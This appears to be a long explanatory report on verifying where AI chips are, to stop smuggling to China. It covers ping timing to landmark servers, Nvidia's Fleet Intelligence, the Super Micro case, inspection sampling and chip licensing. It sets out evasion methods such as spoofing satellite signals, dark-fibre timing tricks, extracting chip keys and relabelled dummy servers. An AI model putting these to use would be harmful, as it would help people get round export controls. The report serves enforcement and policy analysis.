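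This limit is hard to cheat because it comes from physics. Relays and false internet addresses can only slow replies. If a computer in Johor forwarded the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, the extra journey would add about 26 milliseconds. Even if officials allowed for radio and satellite links, whose signals travel at nearly 300,000 km a second, a 4-millisecond reply would rule out anywhere more than 600 km away.

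Replies take longer than the minimum because cables rarely run straight, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A chip that took 10 milliseconds to sign could appear up to 1,000 km away even if it were in the same building as the landmark. A follow-up proposal with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors. It suggests that each landmark send about 20 challenges and use only the fastest reply.

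Most AI chips are not designed to run the whole exchange themselves, so they also need help from an ordinary processor in the same server. The processor handles the messages and the AI chip only signs them. The designers must then ensure that the processor cannot copy the chip's key.

### Combining several landmarks

A reply to one landmark shows only that the chip is somewhere within a circle. The 400 km circle around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra as well as Johor. With several landmarks, the chip must be where their circles overlap. Suppose two landmarks are 500 km apart and each reply puts the chip within 300 km. Each circle covers about 283,000 square kilometres, but their overlap covers only about 22,500, roughly the area of New Jersey.

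Landmarks help most when they are close to the chip, and the follow-up proposal would put more of them near the borders of restricted countries. Taipei, for example, is less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland. A chip that takes 2 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Taipei could be on the mainland, but one that replies in 1 millisecond could not.

Researchers can also narrow the estimate by studying how fast the internet normally is. Landmarks ping one another across known distances and record the delays. In a method that the follow-up proposal takes from Sheng and colleagues (2024), these records give a maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95% of the recorded cases fall below it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another method, in which past data give each landmark $i$ a probability $p_i(x)$ that the chip is at place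 $x$. If the landmarks' errors are independent, the best estimate is the place with the highest combined probability:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x \prod_i p_i(x)$$

Such estimates are tighter than the limit set by the speed of light, but they are easier to cheat because they rely on the chip's connection being about as slow as everyone else's. IAPS warns that a well-equipped adversary could use dark fibre (private lines free of other traffic) to speed up replies and make the chip seem closer to the landmark than it is. Suppose past records suggest that a 30-millisecond reply to Singapore comes from within 1,500 km. A chip in Shenzhen with a nearly perfect line might appear to be in Thailand, though it still could not appear to be within 400 km of Singapore. Officials who want firm evidence should therefore put a landmark near the customer and rely on the physical limit.

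### Why a slow reply proves little

A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore could be up to 4,000 km away, a range that includes Shenzhen. It could also be in a server in Johor with a congested connection, so the delay does not show whether anyone has moved the chip.

An owner can also slow the replies down. A reply that takes 200 milliseconds could come from a chip up to 20,000 km away, or halfway round the world. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that such a wide range could itself be suspicious. The owner would avoid proof of the chip's location but could attract an investigation.

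The method is much better at showing that a chip is near a permitted place than that it is in a forbidden one. To prove that a chip was in Shenzhen, officials would need it to reply quickly to a landmark in or near the city, and a smuggler has no reason to let it do so. Usually the only evidence of diversion would be a slow reply or none at all.

An honest customer's chip can also look distant in every measurement, even if it is nearby, because some internet providers send domestic traffic through another country. The follow-up proposal calls for comparing measurements over hours or days, flagging only consistent patterns and asking the provider about its routes before opening an investigation. It would let a failed check slow down or disable a chip only after thorough testing.

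### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

Satellite positioning is far more precise than signal delay, but the owner controls the receiver and can feed it a false signal to produce a false report. According to IAPS, the equipment to do this can cost as little as about 200 dollars. Satellite signals also pass poorly through the walls of a data centre. DMG MORI reduces the risk of false readings from its machine tools by sending an employee to take them, but doing this every day for a million chips would be impossible.

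An official can also look up a server's internet address in a database that links addresses to places. But the address belongs to the network connection, and an owner can send traffic through a connection elsewhere. IAPS groups address lookup with methods that use nearby mobile masts or wifi routers. It considers these methods probably good enough for checking a company that is very worried about being caught, but too insecure for checking an owner with a strong reason to cheat.

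| Method | Typical precision, according to IAPS | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3–100 m | The owner can feed the receiver a false signal |
| Internet address, mobile masts or wifi | 50–500 m in good conditions | The owner can manipulate the network information |
| Signal delay | 10–1,000 km | The position is rough, and landmarks have to be nearby |

Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their signals cryptographically, which makes the signals harder to fake. The follow-up proposal would use these signals as an extra check at data centres near a restricted border, though the owner would have to install an antenna.

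Another approach checks whether chips stay together rather than where they are. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that constantly contact one another, so anyone who took one would have to take its whole "neighborhood" to avoid detection. This would reveal the theft of a few servers from a large data centre, but not a buyer moving the entire cluster.

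### The H100 prototype and published accuracy

Avellar and Grunewald report that a "rudimentary version" of ping-based verification has worked on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also mentions a demonstration on H100s. A working prototype shows that an existing chip can sign and return a timed challenge, but not how the system would perform across thousands of data centres, some run by people trying to defeat it.

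The published accuracy figures come mostly from research on ordinary computers. According to the follow-up proposal, Kohls and Diaz (2022) located computers in Europe with a median error below 100 km, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 machines. Sheng and colleagues reported similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. These are good results for deciding which country a chip is in, but Europe and the United States have unusually dense networks. Accuracy still needs testing in South-East Asia, the focus of much of the concern about diversion.

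CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Johor Bahru, the largest city in the Malaysian state of Johor, is less than 20 miles from the centre of Singapore. Even at its best, the method might therefore fail to show whether a chip was in Malaysia or Singapore, although it would easily rule out China.

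Estimates of how long the method would take to introduce also differ. Avellar and Grunewald include it among measures that the United States could implement in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high but allows two to four years. The shorter estimate relies on updating the firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he did not think this would be much work for Nvidia. But an update is less useful if owners can restore the old version, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* expresses doubt that the H100's protection against this is secure enough.

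### What the system would cost

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In a 2026 IAPS paper, Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware alone at up to $1 million and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They cite the 2024 report as their source, although its summary gives the much lower total.

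The size of the network may explain the difference. A few landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion might be enough to check that chips are not in China, but locating chips anywhere in the world would take many more. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy globally. With 500 landmarks, the 2026 paper's annual cost range works out to $5,000 to $25,000 per landmark, which is plausible for renting and maintaining a secure server.

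Both estimates are small compared with the price of the chips. At the top of the range, the firmware and one year of landmarks would cost $13.5 million. Spread over a million chips, that is $13.50 per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", while IAPS described the method as relatively cheap. They probably differ because IAPS priced the technology, whereas CSET recommends a larger system that also needs an organisation to track where each chip belongs and inspectors to follow up suspicious results. Staff and travel could easily cost more than the landmarks.

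### CSET's verdict

CSET compared five checks: inspections in person, by video, and by mail; inventory software; and automatic methods such as satellite positioning and pings. It judged each by whether officials could verify its result and repeat it, and by how accurate and secure it was. Only in-person inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The rest were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

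To compare the two methods that passed, inspections and pings, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. That is a strong result for a simulation, but the simulation includes only the smuggling tactics the researchers thought of. CSET still wants inspectors to investigate leads from the pings.

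CSET concludes that location verification would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. But it finds "significant shortcomings" that limit the method's effectiveness and net value, and says these have received too little attention. Feldgoise expects the extra cost to deter some smugglers, but says nobody can know how many.

Given these doubts, the report advises regulators to let each responsible company choose its own method at first, as long as it meets the criteria. BIS could impose one after a testing period. The report also recommends that a single organisation know where each chip belongs and check that it is there, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Otherwise, a distributor might know that it sold a chip to a reseller, and the reseller that it sold the chip to a data centre, but nobody would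 be responsible for noticing that the chip had left the data centre.

CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer that ran them might have to report its own customers.

### Chips that do not reply

Avellar and Grunewald point out that signal delay can locate a chip only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the method would not detect diversion during shipping or storage. A reseller could send a server straight from the warehouse to China, and the landmarks would never have received a reply from it. Officials would notice the diversion only if they knew when the first reply was due.

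A missing reply is weak evidence of diversion, because honest owners' chips may also fail to reply when they are idle or behind a firewall. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of a country's 100,000 AI chips, and none of the diverted chips reply. If 5% of the other 99,000 are also silent on a given day, there will be 5,950 silent chips, and only about one in six will have been diverted.

If only 0.5% of legitimately held chips stay silent for a month, waiting that long shortens the list to 1,495 chips, two-thirds of them diverted. But the delay also gives the smuggler an extra month to use or sell the diverted chips. A chip on the shorter list may still be a spare in its owner's warehouse, so somebody has to visit the building or obtain the company's records to find out.

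### Stolen keys and false landmarks

The timing calculation works only if the secret key is still inside the chip. If someone extracted the key and put it in another device near the landmark, that device could send correctly signed replies fast enough to pass the check while the real chip was being used in another country.

Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's keys are on the chip, and that removing one would require highly specialised tools. Extraction would be slow and expensive if a laboratory had to repeat it for every chip, but a flaw that exposed the keys of all chips of one model would be far more serious. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a hardware fingerprint, which identifies a chip by small physical differences from others of the same model. Their method correctly recognised up to 100% of the chips in small-scale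 tests. It would have to do as well with thousands of nearly identical chips, and after years of wear, before it could replace a key.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary could also target the landmarks, since controlling one would allow them to falsify the travel times directly. Sheng and colleagues designed their method to stay accurate even if a fraction of the landmarks give false readings, because the correct readings outnumber the false ones. That protection is weakest where there are few landmarks. If only one is close enough to give a useful limit, corrupting it may be enough to defeat the protection.

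Even with secure keys and honest landmarks, a ping cannot show who is renting the chip.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already has a monitoring service that could help with location checks. It announced the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for running data centres efficiently. The customer installs a small program on each server to send data to Nvidia's cloud service. Operators can then see how much power the chips draw, how busy they are, where they are overheating and whether all the servers have the same software settings. TechSpot reported that the service also shows the chips' physical location, from a worldwide view down to individual machines.

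By May 2026 the service was generally available and included attestation through Nvidia's own remote service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the tool uses data sent by the servers and communication delays to check whether chips are in an authorised place.

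Fleet Intelligence is a detection tool. Nvidia says the software can only observe. Tom's Hardware notes that the company could not use it to switch off chips it found in China, though the data might help show how they got there. Nvidia has also published the source code, so customers can check what the software does. That may reassure buyers who worry that a foreign supplier could restrict their equipment, as SpaceX has restricted Starlink in Ukraine.

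Fleet Intelligence, however, collects much more than a location check needs, including how hard each chip is working. By contrast, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that a ping to a landmark would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". The workload data could eventually help to detect forbidden uses, but collecting it gives an honest customer more reason to object.

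### From an option to a condition of sale

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. These customers will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits, and Nvidia will continue its own checks at customer sites. Nvidia had already taken a smaller step in South-East Asia, where cloud companies had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

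Making the tool compulsory matters because smugglers will not adopt monitoring voluntarily. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which is a small share of the market. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If the tool were required, a neocloud that refused to use it could at least expect questions from Nvidia.

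The requirement still has gaps. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say in its announcement when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what will happen to a company that refuses. The requirement applies to neoclouds, so a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and does not rent them out may fall outside it. Voltgrid News also reports that the tool's attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer chip generations. The H100 is older than both, although the prototype suggests that the chip could support a timed check.

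Nvidia also has mixed incentives. It both runs the service and sells the chips, a conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid by using a third party. It announced the requirement while under heightened US government scrutiny over its compliance with export controls, so it also had a strong reason to appear strict. That pressure may keep Nvidia honest for now, but outside auditors would provide a more lasting check.

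Nvidia added the requirement two weeks after BIS imposed its licence rule on Malaysia and four other countries, and the requirement did not replace any part of that rule. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He said his company would readily promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. Nvidia cannot offer approval in return, because BIS decides whether to approve a licence and what evidence to accept.

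## Inspections and the smuggling of AI servers

If an AI chip stops replying to pings, someone may have to go to the data centre and look for it. In the largest smuggling case so far, American prosecutors allege that the smugglers filled a warehouse with fake servers to prepare for such a visit. An inspector therefore needs permission to enter the building and a way to tell a real chip from a fake.

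### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw had co-founded Super Micro, a Californian server maker, and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. (The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Liaw's position identifies it.)

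According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a company in South-East Asia order the servers as if for its own use. The servers often went from the United States to Taiwan and then to that company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. False documents named the South-East Asian company as the final user. The company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a figure for only some of the servers that reached China, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

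The men allegedly set out thousands of non-working "dummy" servers where the company was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some were in a warehouse that Super Micro audited in August 2025. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

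Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the charges. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproved. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three men.

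### How many chips reach China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate: by the end of 2025, smugglers had taken computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because a newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than one H100. If the central estimate is right, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power.

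Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Separately, it estimated how many sellers were active on the Chinese black market and how much each one sold, which gave a median of 700,000. The two estimates agree fairly well, although some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

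The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. For the same number of known cases, a 10% rate would imply eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

The Super Micro case and another involving Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to a press report that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

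CNAS (2025) earlier estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000, but it is only partly independent, because Epoch AI based its model of the black market on CNAS's.

Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. False export declarations could explain the gap. Malaysian customs officers found one in October 2026, when they seized $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). But two countries' trade figures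 often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains a controlled chip.

C4ADS (2026) used public shipment records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5 per cent of the value of the purchases in the Super Micro indictment. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

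### Huang's denial and his testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. Nvidia took the same position, which Tom's Hardware contrasted with China's "healthy black market" in Nvidia chips.

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

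The two positions are easier to reconcile in law than in practice. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them to China or planned to. What Nvidia believed matters because a seller's liability depends on its knowledge, but it does not show where the chips went.

Huang also told senators that he had learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, so he knew of it when he made his denial in May 2025. The investigation was a good reason to check Megaspeed's stock of chips, though it was not proof of diversion. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and put the company on a no-sell list in June 2025.

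### Five ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald compare five ways to check where chips are, besides timing their replies. They used judgement to assess costs and give no prices for these five methods.

| Check | Cost | Intrusiveness | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Low for each record, higher when there are many resellers | Not invasive | Low | Forged documents |
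| Site visit | High, mostly staff time and travel | Invasive | High | Replicas, and stock that leaves after the visit |
| Live video from fixed cameras | Lower than a visit once the cameras are in place | Relatively invasive, but only during set-up | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Lower than a visit, with no cameras to install | Relatively invasive | Medium | The site's own staff hold the camera |
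| Random return of chips | No travel, but shipping, storage and trained staff | Relatively invasive | High | Swapped serial numbers, and the need for a full register of chips |

Document tracing follows a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs. Software can do much of the reading. But a chip may pass from Nvidia to a server builder, then to one of a few large distributors and one of many small resellers, often in different countries. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use the method mainly to confirm that American firms are not selling directly to prohibited customers. In the Super Micro case, the paperwork was allegedly false from the start. Records are harder to fake when separate organisations keep them, so comparing Chinese and Malaysian customs data could expose a gap that one company's files would not have shown.

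On a site visit, an inspector counts the chips and compares their serial numbers with a list. That list is often missing, because BIS has records of what exporters shipped but usually not of what a data centre holds today. BIS does require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from "Data Center Validated End Users", as a condition of approving them in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment.

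Even without a list, an inspector can notice that a building is too small for what its owner has bought. According to the Super Micro indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the South-East Asian company "did not have the capacity to store or use" its purchases. Checking its floor space and electricity supply might have revealed more than closely checking serial numbers.

Inspectors see only what is there on the day they visit. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the installation, according to another report that Epoch AI quotes. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the chips among its cases of alleged smuggling.

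Fixed cameras can monitor the chips between visits. Avellar and Grunewald propose using cameras that prove their identity cryptographically, and placing each one in view of another, to make fake footage harder to pass off. They also suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items, so that a cheat would have to fool several systems at once. In the Super Micro case, cameras recorded the alleged relabelling before the inspector arrived. An inspector who only joined a scheduled video call would have missed it.

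In an auditor-directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the data centre and follows the auditor's instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Unpredictable requests make it hard to use a recording or a synthetic video, but they do little against a physical replica, which looks just as convincing on a live feed.

Random return does not require entering the site. BIS or an auditor would pick serial numbers from a central register, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Data centres already remove and replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre with 1,056 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare. Removing a chip may be more disruptive in Nvidia's newest systems, in which several chips share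 a board and a cooling circuit.

Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. This is not conclusive, since a chip could be flown from southern China to Malaysia in a few hours. But a smuggler who had sold thousands of chips to different Chinese buyers would struggle to recover a particular one in time. Embassy staff would also need training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, but CSET judged inspections by mail not secure enough.

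### Trackers hidden in shipments

None of these checks tracks a server in transit. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. The shipments included servers from Dell and Super Micro. Agents hid some trackers in the packaging and others inside the servers.

A hidden tracker works without the buyer's cooperation and before installation, when a chip cannot reply to a ping. It can also lead investigators to the people who handled the shipment. But a tracker in the packaging stops following the servers once they are repacked, as the South-East Asian company in the Super Micro indictment allegedly arranged. Resellers had already begun to look for trackers. Agents used them only for selected shipments under investigation, so trackers could help to build a criminal case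 but not to check on every data centre for years.

Secrecy also risks causing distrust, because an honest buyer who finds an undeclared tracker in a server may wonder what else is hidden inside. Chinese regulators were already questioning Nvidia about alleged backdoors that summer. Disclosing the tracker in the sales contract would cause less distrust, but a smuggler would then know to remove it.

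### How many chips to check

An inspector doesn't have to examine every chip. If a share $m$ of the chips is missing and the inspector picks $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

$$1-(1-m)^n$$

If 2% of the chips are missing and an inspector checks 150 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is $1-0.98^{150}$, or about 95%. This is roughly true whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. However, 2% of 100,000 is 2,000 chips. To have the same chance of detecting a loss of just 200 chips at the larger site, an inspector would need about 1,500 checks.

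The checks also have to be spread across many servers. An AI server usually holds eight chips, and a smuggler is likely to take the whole machine. If 2% of the servers are missing, an inspector who saves time by checking all eight chips in each of 19 servers (152 chips) has only about a 32% chance of selecting at least one missing server. To reach 95%, the inspector has to check 150 different servers.

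One missing chip does not prove smuggling, because it may be away for repair. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year, if each faulty chip were away for a month, about 0.04% of an honest owner's chips would be absent at any time. A sample of 150 chips would include at least one absent chip about 5% of the time. If a chip is missing, the inspector should ask for the repair records before accusing anyone.

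This calculation fails if the owner can choose which chips to show. An owner with 10,000 chips on record but only 150 in the building could present those 150 and pass every time. The inspector must therefore draw the serial numbers from an outside list and reveal them too late for the owner to rearrange the stock.

Replicas cause a different problem, because an inspector can mistake one for the missing chip. Suppose 2% of the chips are missing, the owner has replaced each of them with a replica, and the inspector recognises one replica in ten. Each check then has a 0.2% chance of exposing the fraud, and 150 checks together have a 26% chance. If the replicas look identical to real chips, the chance is zero however many the inspector examines.

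An inspector can restore the original odds of detection by asking for the chip to be switched on and requesting an attestation, a signed reply that a plastic or metal copy with the right sticker cannot produce. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a quick first check and using attestation, which takes longer, for confirmation. The inspector must also make sure that the reply comes from the machine in the room and not from the real chip somewhere else, for instance by disconnecting the machine from outside networks or timing the reply.

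Attestation works best in a running data centre. The alleged replicas stood in a warehouse, where an inspector might find hundreds of boxed servers and no suitable power supply for an eight-chip server, which can draw 10 kilowatts or more. But the inspector could take a few servers at random to a test bench, which would be enough to expose a fraud on the scale that prosecutors allege. If half the servers in a warehouse were fake, testing five would reveal at least one fake about 97% of the time.

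### Who should inspect

BIS is more independent than a private inspector because it does not profit from chip sales, and more powerful because it can refuse the next licence. But it lacks the staff to visit many sites and needs the host country's cooperation. Its parent, the Commerce Department, also has a conflict of interest, because it promotes American exports. Some of the trade offices that would receive returned chips belong to the department's export-promotion service. Officials who approved a sale may also be reluctant to discover that it went wrong. At the December hearing, senators called for a subpoena compelling Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about what he knew.

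Exporters know their products and often have engineers on site, and Nvidia already checks customers' sites. But a chip maker that reports a large customer may lose billions of dollars in sales, and learning more about diversion makes it harder to claim ignorance. BIS forbids sellers to deliberately avoid learning the facts, but deliberate avoidance is difficult to prove.

Personal interests can also hinder inspections. Senators questioned Huang about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. He says he gave the executive no confidential information. In the Super Micro case, if the allegations are true, the compliance team was trying to inspect a scheme run by one of the company's founders, who was also a board member, and a compliance officer cannot easily overrule a board member.

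Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that BIS accredit private auditors, who could carry out any of the five checks and upload the results to a government database. This would provide more inspectors without greatly increasing BIS's staff. Foreign governments may also accept local auditors more readily than American agents. But auditors might not be independent if the exporter or data centre chose and paid them, because an auditor that found too many missing chips might not be hired again.

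Environmental auditing offers a way to reduce this conflict. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with private auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting the factories choose, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. BIS could do the same for chips by charging exporters a fee, assigning the auditors itself and re-inspecting a few sites after each round.

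Independent auditors would still need access to data centres, which BIS could make a condition of each licence. A data centre that turned an auditor away would then receive no more chips. That threat would have little effect on a front company that had already shipped all its chips to China.

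## Chips that need permission to run

Under chip licensing, a chip would run at full capacity only while it held a valid digital permit, which would expire after a set time. Unlike seals, pings and inspections, licensing is a prevention tool. A front company that has already shipped its servers to China loses little by turning an auditor away. It would have much more to lose under licensing, because its customers would be buying machines that stopped working when their permits ran out. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) noted that tools of this kind remained largely policy proposals.

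### The reports of January 2024

Two American think tanks set out the idea within ten days of each other. One of them, CNAS, proposed an "operating license" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, much as a software company renews a product key. A hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip would stop the chip from running if its licence or firmware was out of date. CNAS suggested first sending an early version as a firmware update to chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion.

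RAND published its working paper on 18 January. The subtitle, as given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to "Technical Solutions to Exempt Items" from the control-list codes for AI chips and the computers that contain them. RAND examined two mechanisms, chip licensing and a limit on how many chips an owner can link together. Both reports therefore presented on-chip controls as something that might let companies sell more widely, as well as a way to enforce existing rules.

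### From request to expiry

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* divides a licensing system into a permit, a meter that counts what the chip does, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip. Petrie (2025) gives a detailed design for such a system in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

1. The chip generates a new random number, and its owner sends the number to the licensing authority.
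2. If the authority approves, it signs a permit for that number with its secret key.
3. The owner loads the permit. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has fixed in the circuitry, and checks that the number is the one it generated.
4. The chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance, then subtracts from it with each operation.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another permit.

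The random number prevents the owner from reusing a permit or copying one to another chip. The authority signs the permits, so this scheme, unlike attestation, does not need a secret key inside the chip, where a thief could extract it.

Designers also have to choose what the meter counts. A calendar deadline needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock among the parts that time-based rules require. Counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, avoids this problem. At 2 billion cycles a second, a permit for 90 days of continuous work would allow about 15.6 quadrillion cycles. But the count stops while the chip is switched off, so a smuggler could store the chip for months without using up the permit.

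Petrie has licences expire by default because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. A missing reply to a ping is only weak evidence of smuggling, but a licensed chip that never contacts the authority eventually stops working.

### A 90-day permit on a smuggled chip

Suppose a chip in the Johor server receives a 90-day calendar permit on 1 March. The reseller ships the server to Shenzhen, where the chip starts running on 31 March with 60 days left on its permit. BIS learns of the diversion in April and tells the authority not to renew. The buyer can still use the chip at full speed until the permit expires on 30 May.

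If the chip would otherwise have worked for four years, the buyer gets about 4% of its useful life. A $30,000 chip is then worth roughly $1,200 in Shenzhen, which may not cover the cost of smuggling it. The permit has cut the gain $G$ in the deterrence formula by 96% without anyone catching the reseller.

The example depends on BIS learning of the diversion. A permit is only data, so a front company in Johor could keep renewing permits for chips it had already sold and forward those permits to China. The authority would have to demand evidence of the chips' location before each renewal, such as a fast reply from the chip to a nearby landmark server or a recent audit. Chips that failed this check would automatically stop working once their permits expired, but licensing alone would not detect that they had been moved.

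The shorter the permit, the less time a smuggled chip can run. If permits lasted seven days, the buyer in Shenzhen might get no use from the chip. But an honest owner whose connection to the authority broke would have at most a week to repair it before the chip stopped working.

### Slowing a chip down

When a permit expires, the chip can slow down instead of stopping completely. In RAND's version, it falls to 1% of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a service in which customers pay for a licence to switch on features already built into their processors.

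Ma and Forzani, at Princeton University, simulated finer controls on Nvidia's A100 chip by restricting its memory system, which supplies data to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Cutting one store of fast memory to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% when a language model was reading a prompt, but had almost no effect when it was writing the answer. Making the delay in fetching data from that memory eight times as long mainly slowed the writing instead. The authority could therefore slow one kind of work with little effect on another.

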